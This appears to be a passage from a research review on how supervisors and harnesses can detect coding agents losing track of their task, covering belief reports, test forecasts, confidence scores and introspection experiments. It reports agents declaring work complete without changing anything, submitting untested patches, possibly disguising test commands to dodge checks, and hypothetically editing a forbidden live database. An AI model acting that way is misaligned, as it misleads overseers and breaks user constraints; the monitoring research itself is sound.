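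An agent can also lose credit for a right answer in the wrong form. It gets no credit for giving the target of an edge as "base.py::StageBase" if the answer key has "base.py". Sapunov checked 40 edges that the scorer had marked wrong for Gemini 2.5 Flash and found only two that were made up. In 45% of the 40, the model had confused edge types, typically by listing both an import and a call where the code does both. Another 22% involved files that didn't count as components. A supervisor who saw the raw precision would have thought that the agent was inventing dependencies, which it almost never did.

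Finally, a model may contain information that its output doesn't reveal. *Inside-Out* (2025) tested three language models on factual questions and found that scores computed from their internal activity ranked the possible answers better than any score based on their output. The average relative gap was 40%. The models had learned those facts in training, so the figure may not apply to a codebase the agent has just read.

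Narrower questions can help separate a bad report from a bad belief. Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, studied agents doing simulated household tasks, which sometimes ignored what they had just seen. An agent might see a knife on the table and go off to look for a knife. The researchers paused the agent and added a yes/no question to its history, such as whether the key is in the box. They then compared the scores $\ell$ that the model gave to "yes" and "no" as the first word of its answer. Some questions invite a "yes" whatever the facts are, so they subtracted the result for the same question *q* with an empty history:

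$$\beta(h, q) = [\ell_{\text{yes}}(h, q) - \ell_{\text{no}}(h, q)] - [\ell_{\text{yes}}(\emptyset, q) - \ell_{\text{no}}(\emptyset, q)]$$

A positive value means that the history *h* moved the model toward "yes". In 100 cases of ignored observations, the agents had no strong belief before acting, formed a strong and wrong one as soon as they acted, and mostly kept it after seeing the result. When the researchers added a description of the true state to the history, the agents answered correctly and completed more of the tasks. The agents evidently had wrong beliefs that affected their work, and weren't just bad at answering questions.

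A harness for coding agents could borrow the idea by asking the agent directly about any edge that disappears from its belief report when the code hasn't changed. If the agent answers correctly, it probably still knows about the edge and left it out to keep the report short.

### Asking changes the agent

The agent has to write each belief report and may later read it. Sapunov tested the effects of this by comparing three conditions. In the first, the reports stayed in the agent's context. In the second, the harness prompted the agent only for a final map. In the third, the harness prompted the agent for reports but removed each one from the context afterward.

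| | GPT-5.3-Codex: edges | GPT-5.3-Codex: constraints | Gemini 2.5 Flash: edges | Gemini 2.5 Flash: constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports kept | 0.676 | 0.739 | 0.469 | 0.516 |
| No reports before the end | 0.538 | 0.570 | 0.480 | 0.273 |
| Reports removed | 0.464 | 0.447 | 0.401 | 0.481 |

*F1 of the final map, averaged over three codebases.*

Keeping the reports raised GPT-5.3-Codex's F1 for edges from 0.538 to 0.676, but asking for them and then removing them lowered it to 0.464. The model seems to have used the reports as notes. On one codebase, a more detailed version of the request exposed gaps in the model's map, and it then opened four more of the relevant files than it had before. Gemini 2.5 Flash got no such benefit for edges, but it found many more constraints.

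The drop from removing reports is harder to explain. Sapunov attributes it to the effort and context that writing them takes up, but a report no longer takes up context once the harness removes it. The drop could be due to chance, since there was one run per codebase and a spread of about ±0.13 around the 0.538 average. The gain from keeping reports is larger, though part of it may come from the scoring, since the final map has the same format as the earlier ones and the agent can copy from its last map.

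Writing things down seems to have a much smaller effect on ordinary coding work. In *The Devil Is in the Interface*, Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026) gave agents a choice of extra tools and compared 11,700 runs. One tool let the agent record hypotheses with a confidence level, and another was a scratchpad for free-form notes. Neither made much difference to how many issues the agents fixed. The agents mostly used the scratchpad for reasoning they would have written anyway, and they rarely tracked more than one hypothesis at a time. But they did not have to account for the whole codebase every few steps, so the tools were a much weaker intervention than Sapunov's reports.

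A good description of the codebase may not help the agent much either. Many developers keep a file of project guidance, often called AGENTS.md, which the harness loads into every session. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that these files made four agents take more steps at a higher cost, with no significant change in success. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) reached a similar result in 288 runs and traced the failures mainly to poor implementation rather than to missing knowledge of the repository. If that holds more widely, a complete belief report is weak evidence that the agent will succeed.

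Written beliefs seem to work better when the agent uses them more actively. *Beyond Memory* (2026) describes a harness in which the agent keeps an explicit belief about the current state and a list of what it still needs to find out, and checks that belief as it works. This helped most with tracking changes and diagnosing faults from several clues.

A supervisor has to decide whether to leave the reports in the agent's context. Keeping them might improve the agent's work, but a false statement in one report could carry over into the next, as happened with the false summaries in Woolford and Suzuki's experiment. The supervisor can instead ask for a report in a copy of the session and then discard the copy, which leaves the working agent unchanged.

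### Predictions that a test can check

Asking the agent to predict the code's output would have exposed the mistake in the refund example. The agent believed that the ledger holds dollars, so it would have predicted that the ledger returns 5 for an existing five-dollar payment, when the code returns 500. A map of dependencies would not have exposed the mistake, because the agent could list every dependency of the billing service correctly and still have the wrong unit.

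Ge, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *ANTE*, trained coding agents to make predictions of this kind. The name is short for "Anticipate, Then Execute". Before every action, the agent writes three things:

1. a one-sentence summary of what it has established and what is broken
2. a forecast of whether the test it is about to run will pass or fail (or "NA" if the action isn't a test), and whether the command will finish without an error
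3. a decision to "trust" the forecast or to "abstain"

The harness then runs the action and compares the result with the forecast. The check needs no human or language model to judge it.

The researchers first trained the agent on 12,500 successful runs with these statements added, and then let it learn from its own attempts. A trusted forecast earned 0.05 if it was right and cost 0.0625 if it was wrong. Abstaining cost 0.02. If *q* is the chance that the forecast is right, trusting is the better choice whenever

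$$0.05q - 0.0625(1 - q) > -0.02,$$

or when *q* is above about 0.38. The agent therefore has an incentive to mark some forecasts "trust" even when it expects them to be wrong more often than not. The label works as a training device, but a supervisor shouldn't take it at face value.

During this second stage, the accuracy of test forecasts by the largest model, based on Qwen3-32B, rose from 44% to 69%. The model solved 57.2% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.0% for the same model trained without the statements. A version that wrote only the summary solved 52.4%, so the forecasts and the rewards attached to them account for most of the gain. Ge and colleagues gave the summary no direct reward in the second stage because "nothing checks a summary".

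In one example, a forecast exposed an agent's false belief. The agent was working on a bug in Django's URL checker and had written a script to reproduce it. It wrote in its summary that the checker "currently rejects URLs with newlines outright", and it predicted that the script would pass. The script reported two failures. In its next summary, the agent correctly wrote that the checker accepts such URLs, and it then fixed the bug.

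An agent doesn't always learn from a wrong prediction. In a run on the documentation tool Sphinx, an agent that had completed only the first stage of training predicted that a script would fail, but it passed. Four steps later, the agent made the same prediction from the same hypothesis and was wrong again. The run ended after 41 steps without a fix. A harness could easily report repeated wrong predictions to a supervisor, although Ge and colleagues didn't test whether people would find such reports useful.

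A single wrong test forecast is much weaker evidence that the agent has lost understanding. Even after training, about three in ten forecasts were wrong, and an agent that has forgotten nothing can still mispredict a test because the code is complicated. A drop in accuracy during a run would be better evidence, but the researchers report only how accuracy changed over training.

Forecasts also cover only what the agent chooses to test. In the training runs, only 13.1% of steps ran a test with a clear result. Ge and colleagues describe a Django patch, written by an agent without forecasts, that passed the tests for the issue but broke logins for custom user accounts. The agent had tried to run the login tests, couldn't get them to start, and submitted the patch anyway. A forecast could have helped only if those tests had run. The researchers gave no reward for correctly predicting "NA" because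 an agent could avoid the check by disguising a test command so that the harness can't read the result.

The approach also works outside coding. Wang, Leong and colleagues had household agents predict the result of each action, compare the prediction with what they saw, and rewrite their beliefs. This raised DeepSeek V3.2's success rate by 0.7 to 8 points, depending on the benchmark and prompting method, and helped some small trained models far more.

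### What counts as the truth in a real repository

A program had generated the codebases, so Sapunov could score the belief reports exactly. A real repository doesn't come with an answer key, so the checker has to build one.

The obvious source to check the account against is static analysis, which works out the structure of a program without running it. It handles import lines well but misses many calls. *DyPyBench* (2024) compared static maps with the calls made when 39 Python projects ran, and found that the maps missed 51% of those calls. PyCG, a static analysis tool for Python, does better when measured against maps that people built by hand, and *When Static Reachability Says No* (2026) cites an average recall of about 70% for it. A checker that relied on such a tool would mark many correct statements as errors, especially statements about indirect links like the registry links in Sapunov's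 codebases, which an agent has to read carefully to find.

Recording what happens when the code runs has the opposite weakness, because it misses code that didn't run. In *DyPyBench*, 79% of the calls that appeared only in the static maps were between functions that never appeared in the recorded runs.

Static analysis and test runs work better together, provided the checker treats an edge that neither confirms as unknown. Suppose an agent lists ten edges. Static analysis confirms six, a test run confirms two more, and neither confirms the last two. The list's precision is then between 0.8 and 1.0. If the checker counted the last two as wrong, it would report 0.8 and might raise a false alarm.

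The answer key also has to describe the same version of the code as the report, which is hard to ensure while an agent is editing. Shi (2026), in *Revision-Consistent Code Context for Agents That Edit Their Environment*, gives the example of an agent that renames a function and updates the code that calls it. A search tool might then return the new source code with an old map in which the caller still uses the old name, a combination that never existed in any version of the repository. In 30 trials of such a rename, two existing tools, CodeGraph and codebase-memory-mcp, returned such a mixture every time before they caught up with the edit. Shi's own tool, Codetrip, never did, because it withholds the new version until all its parts are ready.

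Mixtures like this can mislead the agent into looking for a broken call that doesn't exist. They can also lead a checker to record a loss of understanding when the agent is right and the map is out of date. The simplest protection is to save a snapshot of the code when the agent writes its report and build the answer key from it.

The agent's beliefs about its own progress are easier to check. The harness runs every command, so its log shows which tests ran and how they ended, and the version history shows which files changed. If the agent reports that the refund tests pass but the log shows that they failed on their last run, a supervisor can spot the error without analyzing the code.

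Constraints are the hardest part to check. A rule against certain imports can become an automatic test, as in Sapunov's codebases. But an instruction such as "leave the customer database alone" may exist only in the conversation, and compaction may already have removed it from the agent's context. The harness would need to keep its own copy of the user's messages and compare the agent's list of constraints against it. The agent will have reworded the constraints, so a person or another language model has to decide whether they match the originals, and models don't always agree, as the two judges in Salle and colleagues' study showed.

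## Confidence scores from the agent and its output

A confidence score is a number taken from the agent's own words or from the probabilities the model assigned to those words. Unlike a belief report, it needs no answer key, so a harness can compute it for almost any task. The harness can then warn the supervisor when the score drops, but this only works if the score drops when the agent loses understanding, and early enough for the supervisor to act.

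### Stated confidence

Stated confidence is the agent's own estimate, in words or numbers, of how likely it is to succeed or be correct. The harness adds a request for this estimate to the prompt, and the model answers with something like "80". This works with any model and takes almost no extra computation, but Oh and colleagues point out that it lacks a theoretical basis, so nothing guarantees that it is calibrated.

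An agent's confidence score also depends on what the agent is asked. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, compared three ways of asking. In the first, the agent estimated the chance that each web search would turn up something useful. In the second, it estimated the chance that its current line of work would lead to the right final answer. The third put the second question to the model in a separate call after each step. A coding agent could be 95% sure that its next command will run but only 30% sure that it will finish the job, so a supervisor needs to know which question the score answers.

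### Perplexity and entropy

A language model writes one token at a time. Before each one, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If the tokens it wrote had probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$, the perplexity of the message is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right).$$

A perplexity of 1 means that the model gave every token a probability of 1. A perplexity of 2 means that its predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

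Entropy takes into account all the tokens *v* that the model could have written at position *i*, including those it didn't write:

$$H_i = -\sum_v p_i(v) \ln p_i(v)$$

The entropy of the model's next-token distribution is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when every token is equally likely. The harness can average the entropy over the tokens in a message or take the largest value.

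Both measures need token probabilities, which many frontier models don't provide. They also mix uncertainty about meaning with uncertainty about wording, as *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) explains. If a model splits its probability between "The ledger stores cents" and "Amounts are in cents", the entropy goes up even though both sentences give the same unit. On the customer-service tasks of τ²-bench, Oh and colleagues got AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.66 from token probabilities, no better than from stated confidence.

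### Agreement among repeated runs

Semantic entropy removes the effect of wording by comparing several answers to the same question. The harness samples the answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy of the groups. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other. In the version that *HalluScan* (2026) describes, the probability of a group is simply its share of the answers. With *K* answers in *M* groups $C_1, \dots, C_M$,

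$$H_{\text{sem}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{M} p_k \ln p_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{|C_k|}{K}.$$

Suppose a harness asks the refund agent five times which unit the ledger uses. Three answers mean "cents" and two mean "dollars". The shares are 0.6 and 0.4, so the semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) = 0.67. The maximum for five answers, when all of them differ, is ln 5 = 1.61. The entropy is 0 if the agent gives the same answer all five times, whether that answer is "cents" or "dollars".

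The method can therefore detect only errors that vary from one answer to the next. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) call these errors confabulations in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* and describe them as a subset of models' false statements.

Applying the method to a whole task takes a lot of compute, because the agent has to complete the task several times. Li and colleagues used eight runs per question with two models and got AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.84 from semantic entropy. Stated confidence from a single run did better on two of their three benchmarks. The method is also harder to apply to code, since two different patches can both be correct. Oh and colleagues note that high uncertainty at a step may mean that the agent doesn't know what to do, or only that there are several good options. Asking one narrow question several times in copies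 of the session, as in the refund example, would take less compute and give a clearer result.

### Carrying uncertainty from step to step

The harness also needs a way to combine the scores from many steps. Multiplying them doesn't generally work. Suppose an agent takes two steps, gets each right 80% of the time, and correctly states 0.8 for both. The product is 0.64. But if both steps depend on the same belief, they succeed or fail together, and the run succeeds 80% of the time. If the two steps never fail in the same run, it succeeds only 60% of the time. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) make this point formally in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* and find that errors at different steps were linked in real runs.

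Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, combine the steps with a weighted root mean square:

$$U_{\text{run}} = \left(\frac{W_1^2 U_1^2 + W_2^2 U_2^2 + \dots + W_N^2 U_N^2}{N}\right)^{1/2}$$

Here $U_i$ is the uncertainty of step *i*, based on the average log-probability of its tokens. The weight $W_i$ is larger when the agent seems to be off course. To set this weight, a separate model measures how far the agent's work has moved from the original question and how poorly each action fits its result. A small statistical model then estimates whether the run is on track, somewhat off or far off.

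If a run has step uncertainties of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, the last score alone doesn't reflect the early doubt. SAUP's formula gives 0.49 for the whole run with equal weights, and 0.94 if the first step has a weight of 2. On three question-answering benchmarks, SAUP's AUROC was between 0.63 and 0.81, compared with 0.55 to 0.77 for the same kind of token score without propagation. But SAUP needs hand-labeled runs to learn the weights, and it was tested on Llama 3 and GPT-4o, which are now old.

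Almeida, Dasari and colleagues adapted SAUP to coding in *Uncertainty-Aware Self-Correction for Coding Agents*, using fixed weights for different kinds of action. Their harness resampled steps with high uncertainty, which raised the share of issues solved at the first attempt by up to 15.6 percentage points and made runs 1.2 to 3 times as long. Resampling can help even when the steps are chosen arbitrarily, so the gain alone doesn't show that the score identified the right ones.

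Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Sequence to Structure*, treat a run as a network instead of a chain. Their method, RUPA, links the current step to recent events according to how they are related. The agent might be repeating an earlier action, for instance, or responding to an error. With the default settings, the score at step *t* is

$$R_t = U_t + 0.7\,G_t + 0.3\,m_t, \qquad G_t = \frac{\sum_i w_{it}(P_i + Q_{it})}{\sum_i w_{it}},$$

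leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. $U_t$ is the entropy of the current message, $P_i$ is the uncertainty carried over from event *i*, and $m_t$ is an average of earlier scores that gives recent ones more weight. $Q_{it}$ is high when the current step has little in common with the original task. Tool results have no entropy of their own, so their uncertainty comes from signs of trouble such as error messages and empty replies.

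The link weights $w_{it}$ depend on the type of link. A link based on repetition has a default strength of 0.95, while one based only on being the previous step has 0.35. Each further step back reduces the weight by a fifth. So if an agent repeats a command that failed three steps ago, that failure counts for more than the previous step.

### Overconfidence on coding tasks

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested stated confidence on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where the average fix changes 107 lines in about four files. Three models attempted the tasks. For each one, a second agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success. It could read files but not run tests, and it gave its estimate at one of these points:

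- **Before the work**, it saw the issue and the repository.
- **During the work**, it saw the run up to 25%, 50% or 75% of the steps.
- **After the work**, it saw the finished patch. In one version it simply reviewed the patch, and in another it had to look for faults first.

The models solved between 22% and 35% of the tasks, but the estimates were much higher.

| Model | Success rate | Before | After | After looking for faults |
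|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | +35 (0.62) | +39 (0.58) | +26 (0.55) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | +37 (0.64) | +34 (0.55) | +20 (0.64) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | +77 (0.53) | +55 (0.51) | +40 (0.57) |

*Average estimate minus the success rate, in percentage points, with AUROC in parentheses.*

Before starting, Gemini estimated its chance of success at 0.99 on average. Across all the models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed runs were at least 0.7, while only 11% of those for successful runs were below 0.3.

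Seeing the finished patch didn't help the models tell good runs from bad ones. AUROCs were slightly higher for estimates made before the work than for those made after an ordinary review, although with only 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the models from how hard the task is. In one task, on the web browser qutebrowser, the model first estimated a 45% chance of success because the agent might not know the exact name of a browser setting. It raised its estimate to 82% after seeing a sensible-looking patch, but the patch failed.

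The estimates made during the work are the most relevant to loss of understanding. Between the one-quarter and three-quarter marks, Claude's average estimate fell from 58% to 17%, GPT's from 67% to 47%, and Gemini's from 87% to 67%. These drops were about as large in successful runs as in failed ones, and Claude's was slightly larger in successful runs, so they could easily mislead a supervisor who took them as a sign that the agent was losing track. Lin and colleagues likewise found, with four models and runs of up to 50 steps, that stated confidence didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

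Reviewers that looked for faults were 13 to 15 points less overconfident than ordinary reviewers. For example, a patch for the book catalog Open Library added a field to the list of data to fetch. The ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of working. The fault-finding reviewer gave it 25%, because it noticed that another function would still leave the field out of the response. The patch failed. Looking for faults raised the cost per task from $0.23 to $0.52.

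Part of this improvement comes simply from lower estimates. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points on successful runs and 12 points on failed ones, so the search didn't help to separate them. A standard statistical correction of the ordinary estimates cut GPT's calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the fault search. But with an AUROC of 0.58, the corrected estimates must be close to 35% for most runs, so a supervisor learns little from them about any particular run. For Claude and Gemini, the search lowered the estimates more on failed runs than on successful ones, which would be a real gain, but neither difference was statistically significant.

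It isn't clear why the models were so confident. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found overconfidence with three ways of prompting, and suggests that agents tend to justify actions they have committed to. That can't be the whole explanation here, because the estimates were too high even before any code existed. Favoritism toward a model's own work doesn't explain it either, because although GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own.

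Newer models have since replaced all three. The gap also depends on the success rate, so a model that gave the same estimates but solved more of the tasks would be less overconfident. Training may also reduce overconfidence. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) notes that earlier work rewarded models for calibrated confidence in single answers, but not in the eventual success of a long task.

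### Path switching

Li and colleagues found that an agent's stated confidence can work well at the end of a run, at least for research questions. They tested five open models on the text-only part of Humanity's Last Exam and on BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart, which ask for facts that are hard to find on the web. The agents could make up to 80 tool calls to search the web and read pages, and they attempted each question eight times.

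At the last step, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, none of the signals exceeded 0.60, and all were still below 0.70 at the 90% point. Combining five signals in a trained classifier didn't improve on stated confidence alone.

Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to path switching, in which an agent abandons one line of search for another. In their example, the agent has to name someone who was headmaster of a school between the 1940s and 1960s, taught a future Nobel laureate and became an ambassador in the 1970s.

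| Step | Action | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for headmasters who became ambassadors | 70% |
| 2 | Search again with different wording | 65% |
| 3 | Switch to headmasters whose students won a Nobel Prize | 60% |
| 4 | Combine the Nobel and ambassador clues | 55% |
| 5 | Read the Wikipedia page on Francis L. Bartels | 85% |
| 6 | Search for Nobel laureates from Bartels's school | 90% |
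| 7 | Confirm the answer | 95% |

A harness that interrupted the agent whenever its confidence fell below 60% would have stopped it at step 4, the search that led to the right answer. The early scores were for searches that the agent was about to give up. Conversely, an agent can be confident in a lead that it later drops.

On BrowseComp, 87% of runs contained at least one such switch, with an average of 8.5 per run. These counts come from a search for phrases such as "let me try a different approach", which missed about a quarter of the switches that human readers found. Before the last switch in a run, confidence had almost no relation to whether the final answer was right. Five steps after it, the correlation had risen to between 0.3 and 0.5. The same pattern appeared among easy, medium and hard questions, so difficulty alone doesn't explain it.

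But a harness can't use this directly, because nobody knows during a run which switch will be the last. The steps after the last switch also tend to come near the end, when the agent has more evidence. Path switching is a plausible explanation, but the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of the extra evidence.

Halfway through a run, a warning threshold of 90% would catch 96% of the runs that eventually fail, but only 64% of its warnings would be correct. Since 62% of all runs failed, warnings about every run would be correct almost as often. At the end of a run, the same threshold would catch 76% of failures, and 88% of its warnings would be correct.

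The researchers also compared two ways of acting on low confidence. One, from Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, interrupts the agent during the run and makes it reconsider when its confidence falls below 80%. The other restarts the agent if confidence in its final answer is below 90%, and tells it that its previous answer was probably wrong. For a similar number of steps, restarting gave higher accuracy with both tested models on all three benchmarks. An interruption may disturb an agent that would have changed direction anyway, and a restart uses the final score, which is more informative.

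Starting again is easy when the agent has only read web pages. A coding agent may have changed files or a database, so the harness may have to restore them first. Waiting until the end of the run is also riskier if a step can do permanent damage.

### Whether earlier detection is possible

Early uncertainty can help predict failure in coding tasks, despite the claim in the subtitle of *Last Step Matters* that it "cannot predict failure" in long tasks. Li and colleagues also tested three of the models on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, where stated confidence halfway through had AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.78. Only half of these runs contained a path switch, with an average of about two per run. They suggest that an agent is less free to change direction when its earlier commands have already changed the system. If so, its confidence halfway through is more likely to be about the approach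 it will finish with.

Ma and colleagues claim that RUPA detects failures earlier than existing methods. They cut runs short at different points, and RUPA had higher AUROCs than the other scores they tried, especially when only a small or moderate part of the run was available. They tested only one model, MiniMax-M2.7, on Terminal-Bench and on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. The claim is also relative, since RUPA could detect failures earlier than the alternatives and still not be accurate enough to justify an interruption.

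| Tasks | Score | AUROC halfway | AUROC at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research questions | Agent's stated confidence | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Agent's stated confidence | 0.66–0.78 | 0.79–0.87 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Estimate by a second agent on the same model | 0.51–0.64 | 0.51–0.58 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | RUPA | – | 0.50–0.82 |

*The first row gives averages over five models and three benchmarks. The others give the range across models.*

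Ma and colleagues did not compare RUPA with stated confidence in their main experiments. They had tried stated confidence in a preliminary test with Qwen3.5-27B on τ²-bench, where its AUROC was about 0.5. But both papers report results for the same model on Terminal-Bench. There, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.66 halfway through the run and 0.85 at the end, while RUPA reached 0.59 with the whole run available. The two teams used different setups, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it gives little reason to prefer RUPA to asking the agent how confident it is.

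RUPA may outperform the other token-based scores because it also uses signals such as repeated actions and error messages. A small test by Li and colleagues fits this explanation. Another model checked BrowseComp runs for repeated failed searches, and halfway through the runs its AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.56 for stated confidence. At the end, stated confidence was better, at 0.93 against 0.81.

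The much poorer results on SWE-bench Pro are harder to reconcile with those on Terminal-Bench, since both involve coding. The models differed, and a second agent judged the run in one case while the working agent rated its own steps in the other. None of the figures in the table are within-task AUROCs, so some may partly reflect task difficulty.

### Forgetting without doubt

Even a score that predicts failure well may miss a forgotten constraint. Kaddour and colleagues define the quantity they ask for as

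$$P(\text{agent succeeds} \mid \mathcal{I}),$$

where $\mathcal{I}$ is the information available when the agent makes the estimate. If a constraint is no longer part of that information, the estimate can't take it into account.

Suppose a developer tells the refund agent at the start to leave the live customer database alone, and compaction later removes the instruction. The agent then has to correct some old refunds, and the quickest way is to change the records in that database. The agent should consider this plan almost certainly unacceptable if it still has the instruction in its context, but without it the plan looks routine, and the agent might report 95% confidence in it.

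The other scores would probably miss the problem too. The model can describe the plan fluently, with low perplexity. Five copies of the session might all produce the same plan, which would give a semantic entropy of 0. SAUP and RUPA carry forward uncertainty from earlier steps, but there was none in this case. RUPA also compares each step with the original task, but a step that corrects refunds closely resembles a task about refunds even if it breaks a rule.

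An agent could reasonably lower its confidence somewhat after each compaction, given how many constraints Salle and colleagues found missing afterwards. But it would have to apply the same reduction to runs that had lost a constraint and runs that hadn't. This might improve calibration, but it wouldn't help the supervisor find the runs with a problem.

Forgetting is more likely to make an agent uncertain when it leaves a visible gap or contradiction. If the agent's summary uses dollars but the code it has just read uses cents, its answers may split between the two, and semantic entropy will rise. This is more likely for facts about the code, which the agent can reread, than for a user's instructions.

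New evidence can also make a mistaken agent more confident. *Thesis Proposal* (Mao, 2026) describes how a confident but wrong action can produce a misleading result that increases the agent's apparent certainty at the next step. The refund agent might write a function that uses dollars and then a test that expects dollars, and the test would pass. Mao proposes lowering the confidence score when a tool's result contradicts what the agent expected, but that wouldn't lower the score here because the agent expected the test to pass. In one part of τ²-bench, Oh and colleagues found that average uncertainty fell more sharply toward the end of failed runs than toward the end of successful ones.

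None of these studies removed a single fact from an agent's context and measured its confidence before and after, so we have no direct measurement of how often agents forget something without becoming less confident. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* reports a case that fits the argument. An agent resumed a job with a task list that marked nearly everything as done, although the earlier attempt had changed no files. It checked off the remaining items and declared the job complete, again without changing anything. The list gave it no reason to doubt that the work was done. The paper recommends that the new process compare the actual state of the code with a record of the earlier attempt before trusting the list, however confident the agent is.

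## Whether a model can report its own internal state

A supervisor who suspects that an agent has lost track of its task could ask it, and the agent might answer, "I may have lost some earlier context." That answer would be valuable if it came from an internal sign that a belief had gone missing. But the agent could also have inferred it from visible text, such as a notice that the harness has just compacted the session. Or it may have learned in training that cautious remarks sound right at such moments. In Woolford and Suzuki's experiment, nearly every agent showed some awareness of compaction, whether or not it had lost its plan.

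An inference from visible text can be useful, but another model could make the same inference by reading the same log. The agent's own report adds information only if it draws on the agent's activations, the numbers its neural network computes while processing text. Researchers call the ability to make such a report introspection.

### What counts as introspection

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four criteria for a model's description of its internal state:

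1. It is accurate.
2. It is grounded, meaning that a different internal state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer is accurate, but it may just be repeating something it learned in training.
3. The state affects the description internally, and not through the model's earlier output. A model that rereads its last few messages and notices that they are odd doesn't meet this criterion.
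4. The model registers a fact about its state before describing it. If researchers stimulate a model to write "love" and ask what it is thinking about, it may answer "I am thinking about love" only because it has an urge to write that word.

Lindsey doesn't demonstrate the fourth criterion directly, but instead asks the model questions that it couldn't answer from such an urge alone, such as whether it notices an unexpected thought.

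### Concept injection

To check whether a report is grounded, researchers need to know what the internal state really is. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, solves this by putting a known concept into the model's activations:

1. Ask the model "Tell me about bread" and record its activations just before it replies, at one of the layers that process the text in sequence.
2. Do the same for many other words and subtract their average. The result is a vector, or list of numbers, that represents bread: $$v_{\text{bread}} = h_{\text{bread}} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i$$
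3. Start a new conversation. Explain that researchers can inject thoughts into the model, and ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
4. While the model processes the question and replies, add the vector to its activations *h* at the same layer, multiplied by a strength α: $$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\, v_{\text{bread}}$$
5. Run control trials with the same text and no injection.

A reply counts as a success if it is coherent, reports an injected thought and names the right concept. The model must also report the thought before it writes the word, so that it can't infer the concept from its own output. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. The released Claude models had no false positives in 100 control trials.

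The model failed in most trials. Sometimes the concept affected the reply even when the model reported detecting nothing. After "ocean" was injected, one reply read "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed". The successful replies also included unverifiable details, such as how the thought felt.

The explanation in the prompt mattered too. When Lindsey left it out and asked only, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had noticed the injection. A working agent's situation is closer to this one, since nobody tells it in advance what kind of problem to look for. Opus 4.1 is now old, and newer models may do better.

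### Right answers for the wrong reason

*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026) found that injecting a thought into a small model can simply make it more likely to answer "yes". In Llama-3.1-8B, injection increased the preference for "yes" equally when the model was asked about injected thoughts and when it was asked if humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The correlation between the two effects was 0.999 across 40 combinations of layer and strength. Lindsey had checked for this bias in Opus 4.1 and found none, so it may affect only smaller models.

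Hahami and colleagues injected a concept into one of several numbered sentences and asked the model which one they had changed, so a general preference for "yes" would not help it answer. At its best setting, Llama-3.1-8B identified the right sentence about 88% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) raises two further objections. The first concerns experiments in which a model predicts labels that researchers have computed from the model's activations. Success looks like introspection, but the model may be able to infer the label from the input alone. In one such task, the prompt contradicts something the model knows, for example by claiming that Rome is the capital of France, and the model has to predict how strongly its activations favor each answer. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier that received only representations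 of the two names, "France" and "Rome", from before the model had processed them in context. The classifier predicted how strongly the model favored the known answer with an accuracy of 0.50 for Llama 3 70B and 0.57 for Gemma 3 27B, compared with 0.46 and 0.48 for the models themselves.

The second objection is that a model in a concept injection experiment might detect only that something is unusual, without distinguishing a change to its activations from a strange prompt. Singh and colleagues tested this by adding trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B had roughly reproduced Lindsey's results, but they often classified these trials as injections too. When the researchers added "the text was manipulated" as a third possible answer, Llama performed near chance and tended to choose injection, while Qwen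 mostly answered that nothing had happened.

Singh and colleagues conclude only that these experiments haven't shown that models can introspect, not that models can't. The first objection also applies to coding agents. If an agent says it is less sure about the ledger module because it read the file two hours ago, it may have worked this out from the log.

### Reports at chance, with the evidence inside

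*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a larger test on eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. Ferrara gave each model ordinary benchmark questions, altered its activations at one layer, and asked whether its computation had changed. Ferrara compared the answers with those from sham runs, which used the same text and questions but no alteration, so a model that always reports a change gets no credit for being right half the time. Other controls used random alterations and an unaltered copy of the model that could read only the visible text.

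None of the eight models Ferrara tested reliably distinguished real alterations from shams. For the two tested most, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, the AUROC across 11,216 pairs of runs was about 0.5007, where guessing gives 0.5. A comparison of all eight models, with 508 pairs, was also at chance.

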